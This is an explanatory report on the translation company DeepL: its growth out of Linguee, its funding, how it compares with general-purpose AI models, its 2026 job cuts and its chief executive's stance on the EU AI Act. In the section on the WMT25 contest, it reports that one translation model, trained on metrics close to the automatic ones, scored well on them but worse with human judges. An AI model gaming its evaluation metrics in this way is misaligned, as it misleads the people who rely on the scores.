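# DeepL under Gereon Frahling and Jarek Kutylowski, and its place in European AI

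## How did DeepL grow out of Linguee, and who has led and financed it?

DeepL is a company in Cologne, Germany, that sells machine translation and other language software to businesses. Its free online translator went live at the end of August 2017 and soon had a reputation for producing more natural sentences than Google's. DeepL has since added a writing assistant, speech translation and an AI agent that plans and carries out office tasks in several steps. It has more than 200,000 business customers. Jarek Kutylowski (Jaroslaw in full), a computer scientist, has run the company since 2019.

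The company behind the DeepL translator began in 2008 as Linguee, a search engine for existing human translations. The mathematician Gereon Frahling set it up with Leonard Fink. Much of what made DeepL possible dates from those early years, as does the confusion about who founded it.

### A search engine for other people's translations

After his doctorate, Frahling spent about a year in Google's research department in New York, where he had to write a lot in English. He told Prata (2010), a teacher who interviewed him for a blog, that online dictionaries rarely gave him the right word for the context. He knew that the web held millions of professional translations, but he had no efficient way to search them. The idea for Linguee dates from 2007. He and Fink formed Linguee GmbH in December 2008, and the site opened to the public in April 2009, so accounts of its founding differ, giving 2007,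 2008 or 2009.

Linguee collected existing translations rather than producing its own. A web crawler, a program that moves from page to page and copies what is there, looked for the same text in two languages, such as a firm's German and English product pages or the official versions of an EU law. Software then split both versions into sentences and matched them up. The result is called parallel text.

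By Frahling's estimate, Linguee had collected about a trillion sentence pairs, but most were useless because they were poor translations or the output of other computer programs. Linguee trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell good pairs from bad, and kept only the pairs that looked like careful human work. By Frahling's figures, that left about ten million pairs, or 0.001% of the total. Users who searched for a word or phrase saw real sentences containing it, each beside its translation. Linguee fed users' ratings back into the classifier, so its grading improved with use.

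Editors also checked some 500,000 dictionary entries by hand. The site was free and funded by advertising. By late 2013 it had 14 full-time staff, handled more than five million queries a day and had broken even, according to *DeepL*, in which the blogger sulfonilklorida translated a German interview with Frahling into English.

### From searching to translating

Kutylowski joined in 2012 and later became chief technology officer. The leading translation programs were then statistical: they split a sentence into short phrases, looked up the most likely equivalent of each in enormous tables, and joined the results. Linguee had the raw material for such a system but never launched one. In 2017 Kutylowski told Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, that this was because the very large companies had put so much into statistical translation that Linguee "would not have been able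 to close the gap".

What changed the calculation was neural machine translation, which overtook the statistical kind in 2016. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. Training one to translate goes roughly like this:

1. The network receives a sentence in one language, say German, as a string of numbers.
2. From these it computes a representation of the sentence as a whole, in which the numbers for each word depend on the words around it.
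3. It produces an English sentence piece by piece, giving a probability to each possible next piece in the light of the German and of the English so far.
4. The training program compares the result with the English that a human translator wrote, and shifts the weights slightly so that the human version becomes more probable.

After very many such corrections, the network can translate sentences that are not in its training data, without looking up stored phrases.

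The fourth step used Linguee's stock of graded pairs. Every correction pulls the network towards the human translation, so the network picks up clumsy phrasing from poor examples and repeats the mistakes of older translation programs if their output is in the data. Linguee had spent years building a filter against both. Andy Way of the research centre ADAPT told Slator in 2021 that data for neural translation must be of high quality, plentiful, and close to the field where the system will be used. Linguee's pairs met all three conditions. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI-based translation software*, a profile from a German government-backed AI network, puts the training material at more than a billion translated sentences, many of them from the European Union and similar bodies. That is a hundred times the number implied by Frahling's 2010 figures, so either the collection had grown by that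 much or the two figures count different things.

It is less clear whose idea the translator was. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, Frahling had thought of a full-text translator years earlier, when the technology could not yet support one. Kutylowski told a writer for the American Translators Association that a translation engine had only begun to occur to them about a year before the launch. Both accounts could be true if Frahling had long wanted a translator but planning began only then. Linguee first tried neural networks on its own quality checks, found that they also did well at translation, and moved staff over from other projects. Kutylowski led the translation project from 2016. At the launch the company had 20 full-time employees, about half of them engineers, more than 500 freelancers who checked quality, and a supercomputer in Iceland, where electricity is cheap. The translator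 covered seven languages.

It is hard to judge from outside how much of DeepL's quality came from the data. Some evidence suggests that the data mattered. Slator found the first version better at technical texts than at journalism, and although Kutylowski disputed that verdict, he agreed that results depend on how well the training data reflect the text being translated. But DeepL has also credited the design of its networks. In a passage that sulfonilklorida quotes, the company conceded that its big competitors had more training data, but reported that its own designs beat the best-known public ones when it trained both on the same data. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepL, as Slator noted in 2021, avoids publishing research papers.

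Graded pairs are also no longer the only way to train a translation system. A large language model (LLM), a large neural network trained to predict text that is mostly in one language at a time, can also learn to translate. General-purpose LLMs such as Claude, GPT and Gemini do this among many other tasks. DeepL trains its models on both translations and single-language text. Kutylowski told TNW's *Inside DeepL* (2024) that a lot of work goes into balancing the two, because a model learns to carry meaning across from translations and to write well in the target language from single-language text. By then the company was training its own LLMs, and in July 2024 it released one that specialises in translation.

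### Who counts as the founder

On 22 September 2017, a few weeks after the launch, Linguee GmbH changed its name to DeepL GmbH. In 2021 Kutylowski converted it into DeepL SE. An SE is a public limited company under EU law that does not have to be listed on a stock exchange. DeepL is still the same company that Frahling and Fink formed in 2008.

DeepL gives a different account. In announcing its latest funding round, DeepL (2024) described itself as "Founded in 2017 by CEO Jaroslaw (Jarek) Kutylowski" and mentioned neither Frahling nor Linguee. In July 2019, Slator called Kutylowski a co-founder who had been there since 2012, and wrote that Frahling "founded Linguee in 2009 and launched DeepL in 2017". The law firm Taylor Wessing has given two accounts. Taylor Wessing (2018), acting for an investor, dated DeepL to 2009 and explained that Linguee had renamed itself. Taylor Wessing (2023), with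 the same lead partner but now acting for DeepL, named Kutylowski as the founder and left Linguee out. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, wrote that Kutylowski, "a former Linguee technology head", founded DeepL in 2018, which is wrong because the translator was already public in 2017.

Accounts of who founded DeepL differ because some mean the company and others mean the translator. Kutylowski cannot have founded the company, which was more than three years old when he arrived, but he led the project that produced the translator and grew into today's business. It is therefore fair to call him the product's founder, though misleading to call him the firm's. Slator's credit to Frahling for the launch also makes sense, because Frahling was chief executive at the time. Porta Polonica's *“A grounded visionary”. DeepL founder Jaroslaw Kutylowski*, a profile from a site on Polish life in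 Germany, perhaps gives the most accurate description, that DeepL began "under the umbrella" of Linguee. These accounts hardly mention Fink, the other founder of 2008.

### The handover of 2019

Frahling studied mathematics in Cologne and took a doctorate in computer science at Paderborn in 2006. His 2010 interview dates his year at Google to 2006 and 2007, while his 2013 interview puts it a year later. The bibliography *Gereon Frahling* lists at least 12 papers between 2005 and 2017, several of them on clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items, and on data streams. Work on data streams looks for ways to summarise data in a single pass when they are too large to store. That background could plausibly have led him to the idea of sifting a trillion sentence pairs. His last listed paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2017, the year DeepL launched.

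Kutylowski moved from Poland to Germany at 12 and, as he told TNW, started school there without knowing any German. When Slator asked him in 2017 how DeepL would affect the market for human translators, he said he was "an engineer and not a businessman".

Less than two years later, on 6 July 2019, DeepL announced that Kutylowski would take over from Frahling as chief executive and Frahling would become head of research. Kutylowski told Slator that business was going very well, growth was accelerating and the next phase would be more intense. He said the change let him concentrate on running the company and developing products, "while also freeing up our research talents" to work on the technology and overall product strategy. A company would give these reasons in any case, but they fit DeepL's circumstances. It had taken on a large American investor some months before and had doubled its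 staff since the start of the year, to nearly 50.

Frahling described the new job on LinkedIn as developing and improving AI "to translate and understand texts". According to some accounts, he decided to leave the company altogether in 2019, as its focus shifted to the translator, in which case he held the research post only briefly. There is no reliable account of what he has worked on since.

### Who paid for it

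For most of its first decade the company needed little outside money. Its sole investor in two early rounds, in 2009 and 2010, was btov (now b2venture), a venture capital firm with offices in Germany, Switzerland and Luxembourg, which invested undisclosed amounts. Advertising provided the rest of the company's funding. Slator found in regulatory filings that the company made a profit of €1.3 million in 2016 and €1.2 million in 2017, the years in which Linguee built and launched the translator.

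Benchmark became DeepL's first large investor in November 2018, after the product had proved itself. The Californian firm, which had backed Twitter, Uber and Instagram, took 13.6% of the shares, and btov invested more money alongside it. Neither the price nor the valuation is public. DeepL had 25 full-time staff at the time and said it would spend the money mainly on research and development. Its full-time staff grew from 43 in 2019 to 86 in 2020, while annual profit fell from €950,000 to €142,000, which Slator took as a sign of heavy reinvestment.

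In January 2023 IVP, Bessemer Venture Partners, Atomico and WiL invested in DeepL for the first time, and Benchmark and btov invested again. DeepL's *Partnering for progress* (2023) gave the valuation as €1 billion. The parties agreed not to disclose the amount raised, but TNW cites an estimate of €100 million, and the news site Tech.eu lists €93 million in its funding database.

The valuation nearly doubled in the next 16 months, reaching $2 billion in May 2024, when DeepL announced a $300 million investment led by Index Ventures. ICONIQ Growth and the venture arm of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined the round, and IVP, Atomico and WiL invested again. YPOG (2024), Atomico's law firm, also lists GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. By then DeepL had American, Canadian and Singaporean investors as well as its first European backer. Apart from Benchmark's 13.6% in 2018, the sizes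 of their stakes are not public.

Only part of the $300 million went directly into DeepL, according to Mainsights' *DeepL raises USD 300m in funding round* (2024), which summarizes reporting by the business daily Handelsblatt. In such deals, investors normally use the rest to buy shares from existing holders. Tech.eu's total of €351 million for the two rounds therefore probably overstates what the company received. DeepL also took out a $75 million loan in January 2025 from a lender whose name is not public, according to figures from the financial data provider PitchBook, which osna.fm's *DeepL IPO* relays from Handelsblatt.

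In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that DeepL was talking to advisers about going public in the United States, possibly as early as 2026 and at a valuation of up to $5 billion. DeepL declined to comment, according to heise's *DeepL is apparently considering an IPO on the US stock exchange*. The $5 billion was a goal that unnamed sources described to Bloomberg, and no investor has bought shares at that valuation.

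A change of finance chief also suggested that DeepL was preparing for a listing. The company parted with Markus Harder in 2025, and people close to it told Handelsblatt that his lack of experience in preparing a listing had played a part. His successor, Martino Cadoni, arrived in November. DeepL's *Scaling trust in AI* credits him with a lead role in several listings, including that of the payments firm Klarna in New York that September.

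DeepL had not gone public by September 2026. heise's *Cologne AI translator DeepL lays off a quarter of its workforce*, from earlier that year, dated the company's last major funding round to May 2024, and in June Tech.eu's database listed no later round with a date. Kutylowski sounded in no hurry to list the company. In Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026), published on 21 September, he saw a "lot of advantages" in being private.

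## Can a translation specialist compete with general-purpose AI models?

When DeepL launched its translator in 2017, it competed with other translation programs. Today a company that pays for Claude, GPT or Gemini already has a capable translator, so DeepL has to give it a reason to buy another. The evidence suggests that a specialist can still compete, though more on speed, cost and control of terminology than on how well it translates ordinary written text, where the best general-purpose models have at least caught up.

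### What DeepL sells

DeepL launched its first paid product, DeepL Pro, in March 2018. It removed the free translator's length limit, and DeepL promised not to store subscribers' texts, which matters to law firms and banks. Subscribers could also pay for a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send text to DeepL and receive the translation. An online shop can use it to translate every new product description automatically.

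DeepL's later products go beyond translating documents. DeepL Write, which opened to the public in January 2023, improves the wording of a text without changing its language. DeepL Voice followed in November 2024, with translated captions for Microsoft Teams and Zoom meetings and a mobile tool for in-person conversations. DeepL Agent, from November 2025, takes instructions in plain language and operates a company's software to carry them out. Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce* gives maintaining customer records and handling customer service as examples.

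In April 2026 DeepL added voice-to-voice translation, which lets each person in a meeting hear the others in their own language. In September it released models that also keep the speaker's tone, pace and hesitations, at first in 14 languages, according to Technologist's *DeepL übersetzt jetzt auch Stimme, Tonfall und Emotionen* (2026). Reports in April said voice-to-voice translation covered more than 40 languages, whereas Technologist reported more than 30.

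It is hard to say how well all this sells, because there is no reliable public figure for DeepL's recent revenue. DeepL (2025) was already reporting 200,000 business customers in November 2025, and DeepL (2026) gave the same number of "business teams" the following June, which reveals little about growth. The company also counts nearly half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, among its users, but that could mean anything from a company-wide contract to use by a single department.

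### How delay builds up in live speech

DeepL's voice-to-voice system works in three steps, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages*. One program turns speech into text, DeepL's translation engine translates it, and a third program reads the translation aloud. Each step has to wait for the one before.

Suppose a German speaker says "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben", which means "I did not sign the contract yesterday". English needs the verb near the start, but in German it is the last word, so the translator cannot safely begin until the speaker has finished. With invented but plausible timings, the delay adds up like this:

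| Step | Time added | Time since the speaker began |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker reaches "unterschrieben" | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| The recogniser settles on the text | 0.3 s | 3.3 s |
| The engine translates it | 0.3 s | 3.6 s |
| The synthetic voice starts | 0.4 s | 4.0 s |

The listener hears the first English word one second after the speaker stops. That delay is tolerable, but the speaker may continue without a pause. If every German sentence takes 3 seconds and its English version takes 3.5, the English voice falls another half second behind with each sentence, and the delay reaches 5.5 seconds by the tenth.

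The engine could start sooner by guessing how the sentence will end. That works for captions because the program can correct them, but it can't take back a spoken word that listeners have already heard. In tests of meeting software for Slator's *Language Quality Assessment of AI Translated Captions*, one caption changed from "When you make a demand" to "When you make a claim".

Speech recognition errors also carry over into the translation, and a better translation engine can only partly make up for them. Slator found that Google Meet had turned "a company like Merck" into Spanish as "una empresa como Killing", presumably because the recogniser misheard the name. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) also found that speech was harder to translate than news, social media posts or fiction, and thought errors in the automatic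 transcripts were the likely reason.

### Why DeepL builds its own models and keeps them closed

DeepL's 2017 translator used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines a word with its close neighbours, so connecting words at opposite ends of a long sentence takes several layers. By 2021 DeepL had adopted parts of the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, though it said it arranged them differently from a standard transformer. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, compares every word directly with every other word. In "The contract that the two firms signed in March has expired", it can link "has expired" to "contract" in one step.

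DeepL (2024) announced a translation LLM in July 2024. According to heise online's *DeepL expands its offering and uses large language model for translations*, the company trained it on proprietary data collected over seven years, and thousands of language experts "tutored" it. The model initially translated Japanese, German and simplified Chinese to and from English, and DeepL now says it covers more than 100 languages.

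In a talk at the re:publica conference in May 2025, available in English in CEOInterviews' *DeepL Dive* (2025), Kutylowski said that DeepL's earlier models were already not very different from LLMs. He said its current models differ from Claude or GPT mainly in their training, which prepares them only to translate or improve text.

On a podcast in July 2026, Kutylowski argued that a model built for one purpose can be more accurate, respond faster and cost less than a large general one, according to the summary in CEOInterviews' *Jaroslaw Kutylowski*. The specialized model can be faster and cheaper because it can be smaller. A general-purpose model also has to store knowledge of programming, chemistry and much else, and a larger model usually needs more arithmetic for every word it writes. Kutylowski added that companies increasingly use routers, programs that send each task to the most suitable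 model. A customer with a router can send its translations to DeepL and use Claude or GPT for everything else.

His reason for not publishing the models is commercial. He told re:publica that almost every company already buys from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. If those firms caught up with the rest of DeepL's product, they could adopt its open models, and DeepL would have paid for the research. The argument makes sense as long as DeepL's models are better than the ones others give away.

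### Is DeepL still more accurate?

In a 2025 paper, researchers found that general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude and Gemini, ranked higher than translation services such as DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. The paper introduced the test set they used, WMT24++, which is based on English texts from the 2024 contest of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The researchers collected human translations of these texts, extending the set to 55 languages and dialects.

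The paper has two main limits. DeepL offered only about 33 languages at the time, by Kutylowski's count, so it could compete in only part of the test. The rankings also came entirely from automatic metrics, which are programs that compare a translation with a human one or predict the score a person would give it. The researchers left human evaluation for later.

Such metrics were badly misleading at the next WMT contest. A specialised model called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic scores in almost every language pair, but did considerably worse when Kocmi and colleagues had people mark the translations. Its developers had used closely related metrics to train it, so it had probably learned to score well on them.

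Human judgement did not reverse the overall pattern, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people assessed. Specialists did win in some pairs. In English to Chinese, Algharb, a specialist built on a fairly small open model, beat Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude. The organisers also entered three commercial translation services under code names. Two never reached the human evaluation, and the third did no better than third or fourth place, in English to Serbian. DeepL may have been one of the three, in which case it did not win any language pair.

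Human tests that name DeepL are small and give it a better result. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests, annotators compared English-to-Slovak translations from five systems. DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the same for carrying over the meaning (3.73), and DeepL was slightly ahead on fluency (3.70 against 3.62). The researchers chose DeepL for the rest of their work. In *Edustories* (2026), a collection of Czech classroom case studies, the newer GPT-5.2 matched DeepL on meaning in a manual check of 50 samples. Both tests involve European languages, where DeepL has the longest experience, and both GPT models are now out of date, so a tie there is not very reassuring for DeepL.

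DeepL does better against other specialist translation systems. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised texts, it produced better raw translations than Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation. But after people edited the output, human evaluators rated the versions based on Systran's translations highest, which might matter more to a firm that always has its translations edited.

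*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that general-purpose models usually scored below the dedicated Google and Microsoft systems in languages with little training data. The study used older metrics, which mostly count overlapping words or letters, so its rankings need the same caution as those of WMT24++.

When DeepL launched its LLM, it reported that language experts in its own blind tests preferred the new model to Google Translate 1.3 times as often as the reverse, to ChatGPT-4 1.7 times and to Microsoft 2.3 times. That means DeepL won about 57% of the comparisons with Google and 63% of those with ChatGPT-4, excluding ties. The lead over ChatGPT-4 is substantial, but DeepL had not published the research, as Fortune (2024) noted, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since.

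These gaps may matter less than they used to. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue that standard tests are nearly saturated, meaning that the leading systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. They collected 3,456 examples that most systems still fail on. When translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, for instance, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a word for female nurses. Such examples show that translation is still an unsolved problem, but a customer who sends DeepL a product manual will seldom encounter one.

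### Speed, cost and terminology

Kutylowski's other two arguments, speed and cost, are stronger. Gemini won the 2025 contest with its reasoning mode on, so it wrote out its thinking before each translation. It cost about $251 to run, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1, and produced nearly five times as much text. The extra text also takes time to generate, which is a problem in live conversation.

The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) shows the same pattern in a newer comparison. It describes a translation model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time. On the team's tests, the model averaged 88.5 out of 100, narrowly ahead of every general-purpose model that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, several of them overtook it. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 92.1, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 84.3 to 94.1, though DeepSeek's score may be inflated because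 the same model was one of the two judges. On a second scale with a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 83.3 and Tencent's model scored 81.9. Tencent's model comes close to the best on both scales, and Tencent says it beats some models that need more than 30 times as much computing.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) contains similar evidence. When professional translators marked errors in the translations, a version of the Gemma model tuned for translation clearly beat the general version in most language pairs.

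Specialisation therefore helps, but neither study tested DeepL. The studies also weaken the argument for closed models. Tencent and Google have both released their specialised translation models, so a rival can get a good one even if DeepL doesn't publish its own.

Terminology is a more promising advantage. A bank or a drug company wants the same term for the same thing in every document, and DeepL lets customers enforce this with glossaries. In 2025 Intento, a firm that compares translation software, assessed 46 systems, including DeepL, and found that translation tailored to a customer's requirements beat generic engines.

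Glossaries also complicate the result that DeepL now advertises most, a score of 96.4 out of 100 for DeepL Voice. The score comes from Slator's caption study, in which 28 linguists judged five meeting tools across 14 language directions without knowing which was which. Google Meet, Teams and Zoom scored between 87 and 90. Scores on this scale run high because a zero would require every possible error at maximum severity in every passage. The failure rates are more informative, at 3% to 5% of passages for DeepL's two versions and 15% to 21% for the others.

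DeepL commissioned the study, as it disclosed in its press release of 25 March (DeepL, 2026). Slator says that it designed the method itself and kept full editorial control. But Slator gave DeepL a glossary and an informal tone setting, and ran the rivals on their standard settings. That is a fair test of what a customer can buy, but it cannot show whether DeepL's underlying model is better. The study also used only about 12 minutes of audio per language, and it assessed captions, not the quality or delay of spoken output. It did not include a general-purpose model. By June DeepL was citing an "independent Slator assessment" without mentioning the commission, and *Why learn German when AI can talk for you, asks DeepL CEO* (Wilks, 2026) repeated the description.

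### The 2026 job cuts and the new management

DeepL changed much of its management before it cut jobs. Gonçalo Gaiolas took the new post of chief product officer in October 2025, and a new finance chief arrived a month later. In January 2026 Detlef Krause, who had led ServiceNow's expansion in several regions, became chief revenue officer, and Gavin Mee, formerly of the automation firm UiPath, became chief operating officer. DeepL called 2025 its "strongest year yet", according to Slator's *Deepl Hires Two Tech Veterans as CRO and COO* (2026).

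Less than four months later, on 7 May, the company announced that it would cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce of just over 1,000. Eurofound's *DeepL, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026), a record kept by an EU agency, describes the effect as immediate and spread across the whole organisation. DeepL still reported more than 900 employees in June, which notice periods might explain.

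Kutylowski called cutting around 250 jobs the hardest decision of his career and gave AI as the reason. According to The Decoder's *AI translation company DeepL cuts around 250 jobs*, he wants an "AI-native" company in which small teams use AI for work that once took whole departments. By his account, DeepL was not in trouble, and the right time for such a move was "before you have to". He leads a small task force that is to rethink how the company develops products and wins customers.

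Kutylowski's plan to reorganise is well documented, but that does not show that AI can do the work of 250 people. Techzine was sceptical, pointing out that companies often use AI as an excuse for layoffs. General-purpose models may have been taking DeepL's customers, but this is only an inference. Kutylowski did not give it as a reason, and Eurofound mentions only a wish to stay competitive. The translation tests make the idea plausible, but a simpler explanation is also plausible, that DeepL wanted lower costs because it was considering a stock market listing. DeepL does not publish revenue figures, which might settle the matter.

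While it was cutting jobs, DeepL was spending on voice technology. In June it took over the team and technology of Mixhalo, a San Francisco company that sends live sound to thousands of listeners within 20 milliseconds, and opened its first office in the city. The deal should help DeepL serve conferences and stadiums. It will do little to shorten the delay in translation itself, because the system may have to wait for the verb at the end of a German sentence, which can take a hundred times as long as sending the sound. Live speech is still a sensible investment for DeepL, because general-purpose models are most accurate when they have time to reason, and live translation doesn't allow that time.

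DeepL's move into agents is harder to defend. Kutylowski expected 2026 to be the "year of the AI agent", and Slator reported that Krause would focus first on getting DeepL's agent into large companies. But operating office software is a general task, so DeepL's long experience with translation gives it no obvious advantage over the makers of general-purpose models, who also sell agents.

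## What does Kutylowski want from European regulation and industrial policy?

DeepL competes with some of the world's richest companies, and since 2025 Kutylowski has spoken increasingly about how governments could help European firms compete. He wants lighter rules, AI models made in Europe and a higher standing for technology companies. In November 2026 he also signed a letter asking for public money. His argument for European models is serious, but his complaint about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is harder to support from DeepL's own case, because the Act's heaviest duties probably do not apply to a translation service.

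### From re:publica to the AI Act remark

In February 2025 Kutylowski told German television that Germany and Europe had too few strong AI companies, according to the transcript *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025). He went into more detail at re:publica that May. The organisers had billed his talk as covering "regulation as an opportunity" (*#rp25 Speaker Jarowslaw Kutylowski*, 2025), but he was less enthusiastic about it on stage. In the English version from CEOInterviews, he said DeepL proved that a company can grow in Europe despite somewhat more bureaucracy. But he added that the more rules a company faces, the more likely it is to turn to markets where progress is easier, and that an AI company that stops moving falls behind.

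Kutylowski thought money mattered more than rules at the start. He called financing the most important question for a young company, because Nvidia will supply chips to one that can pay for them. He preferred private investors, and thought a good team with a good idea should be able to find them. If it couldn't, he took that as a sign that the company was not well placed. Private financing worked for DeepL, but Linguee had advertising income while it built up its data. A company that needs years of expensive research before it has anything to sell might fail to find private investors even if it is well placed.

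When the interviewer asked Kutylowski what he would like from politicians, he said he wanted technology to have a higher standing in German society, and named France as the model. He said Paris had become known as a technology centre largely through publicity, which costs little. He did not ask for subsidies or a change in the law, and added that he was not very active in politics himself.

Six months later he was more outspoken. According to Table.Media's interview "The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act" (6 November 2025), he considered the Act a hindrance and wanted Europe to be bolder. The easiest way is not necessarily the best, so the remark falls short of a demand for repeal. It is also unclear which duties he had in mind. At re:publica he had spoken about regulation in general, without singling out any part of the Act.

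### The Chancellor's strategy group

Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation first met on the day the interview appeared, and DeepL announced the next day that Kutylowski had joined. The German government calls the group its highest advisory body on technology and innovation. Merz, his chief of staff and the ministers for the economy, research and finance are permanent members. Kutylowski sits on its eight-member steering committee with the heads of the Fraunhofer Society and the Jülich research centre, a co-founder of BioNTech and others from science and industry.

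In DeepL (2025), Kutylowski said he was joining the German government's Strategiekreis für Technologie und Innovation to represent "the AI industry perspective". He expected larger productivity gains from AI than from the internet or cloud computing, and said it was not too late for Germany to take a leading role. He spoke of growth, resilience and technological sovereignty, but did not mention the AI Act. Bundesregierung's *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“* (2026), a reply to parliamentary questions from the Greens, describes the job a little differently, saying that the government appoints members as individuals and looks for independent judgement.

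The same reply shows that outsiders can learn little about the group. It meets when needed, takes no decisions on government policy and has no duty to report to parliament. The government will not publish its internal papers in full, to keep the discussions confidential. It also said that no method could separate the effect of one advisory body from other influences on innovation.

The first meeting dealt with AI and the defence industry. Cyberagentur, the federal agency for cybersecurity research, reported that its research director used the meeting to ask for a law giving the agency more freedom. The group returned to both topics in March 2026 and also discussed how to strengthen German innovation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation Consults on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kutylowski's seat gives him access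 to the Chancellor, but neither account mentions a decision or recommendation by the group, so no documented result can be credited to him.

### Which of the Act's duties could apply to DeepL?

Three sets of duties matter here: those for general-purpose models, for high-risk uses and for transparency.

The makers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough numerical test for models that generate language, which is whether training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the model's weights times the word pieces in its training data. For an invented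 model with 10 billion weights and 2 trillion word pieces, that gives:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³

That is just over the threshold, and DeepL's translation models could well be over it too. But under the guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech, for example, does not count as general-purpose even above the threshold, because its range of tasks is so narrow. By Kutylowski's account DeepL's models are similarly narrow, so they probably fall outside the category, though this is an inference from the guidelines' wording and not a regulator's ruling. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold.

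High-risk uses are those where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as hiring, exams, asylum decisions and court rulings. Among other duties, companies that provide systems for these uses must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage their data properly and keep logs of what the system does (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, and its introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example. It also exempts systems that improve work a person has already done, and the example there is polishing the language of a draft, which DeepL Write does. Verfassungsblog found the exceptions disappointing because they could let dangerous systems escape regulation. That worry is reasonable for translation, because if an asylum office uses DeepL to translate an applicant's letters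 and a mistranslated date makes the applicant's story look inconsistent, the official may never notice that the software caused the problem.

DeepL Agent could bring the company closer to being covered by these rules. A system that filters job applications is high-risk, and a customer could tell an agent that operates office software to do this. But if DeepL had not intended the agent for hiring, most of the provider's duties would pass to that customer.

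The transparency rules are the most likely to affect DeepL directly. Companies whose systems generate text, sound or images must mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. Systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning are exempt. Translation software replaces every word but is meant to keep the meaning, so it is uncertain how far the exemption covers it. The exemption is less likely to cover DeepL's spoken translations, since the system creates a new voice recording, and its latest models also carry over the speaker's tone and hesitations. Users may also have to disclose a synthetic voice if listeners could mistake it for the real person.

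In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules but left most of the timetable in place:

| Duties | Original start | Current start | Likely effect on DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | probably none for its translation models |
| Transparency | August 2026 | unchanged, with a few months' grace for marking output from older systems | direct, especially for speech |
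| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | limited for translation, possibly more for DeepL Agent |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | little |

The last column is an interpretation of the Act. If it is right, DeepL needs some legal advice and some engineering work on its voice products to comply, which is a real but modest burden. Kutylowski may have been thinking of European AI companies in general, many of which make broader products. DeepL's success doesn't settle the question, because it reached its $2 billion valuation in May 2024, before the Act took effect.

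### The campaign for delay and the case for the Act

Other executives have explained their objections in more detail. In June 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 150 of them warned in the *Open Letter EU AI Act* that it could leave Europe behind the United States in productivity (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). The signatories included the head of Atomico, which has invested in DeepL, but not Kutylowski.

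In July 2025 a second group asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. Forty-six executives signed at first, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), and the list published by the EU AI Champions Initiative has since grown to nearly 60. The signatories include Mistral's Arthur Mensch, ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski and Grazia Vittadini of Lufthansa, who now sits with Kutylowski on the strategy group. Neither Kutylowski nor anyone else from DeepL signed. He was also not among the seven chief executives who called for lighter regulation in a 2026 article covered by The Stack.

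The July letter's best argument was that companies lacked the guidance they needed to prepare. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start within weeks, but the Commission had not released the code of practice meant to explain how to meet them. The technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready either. In a separate letter that month, the heads of more than 30 start-ups called the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb". They feared that countries would apply unclear rules differently, which would favour American companies with more money for lawyers (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

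Companies got part of what they wanted. They gained 16 more months to comply with the rules for the listed high-risk uses, but the duties for general-purpose models started on time. TNW's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* linked the delay to a meeting between several chief executives and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in late April 2026, after which the EU institutions began to act within a week. The meeting may have sped up the process, but the Commission had already proposed changes to the Act in November 2025.

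Supporters of the Act think the greater danger is weak enforcement. Researchers, civil society representatives and members of the European Parliament wrote to von der Leyen asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over the riskiest general-purpose models. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director was another signatory. The letter's demand would hardly affect DeepL, whose models are unlikely to be in that class. The delay to the high-risk rules also does harm that the companies asking for it do not suffer. Until December 2027, a person whom hiring software wrongly rejects goes without the protections the Act was meant to provide.

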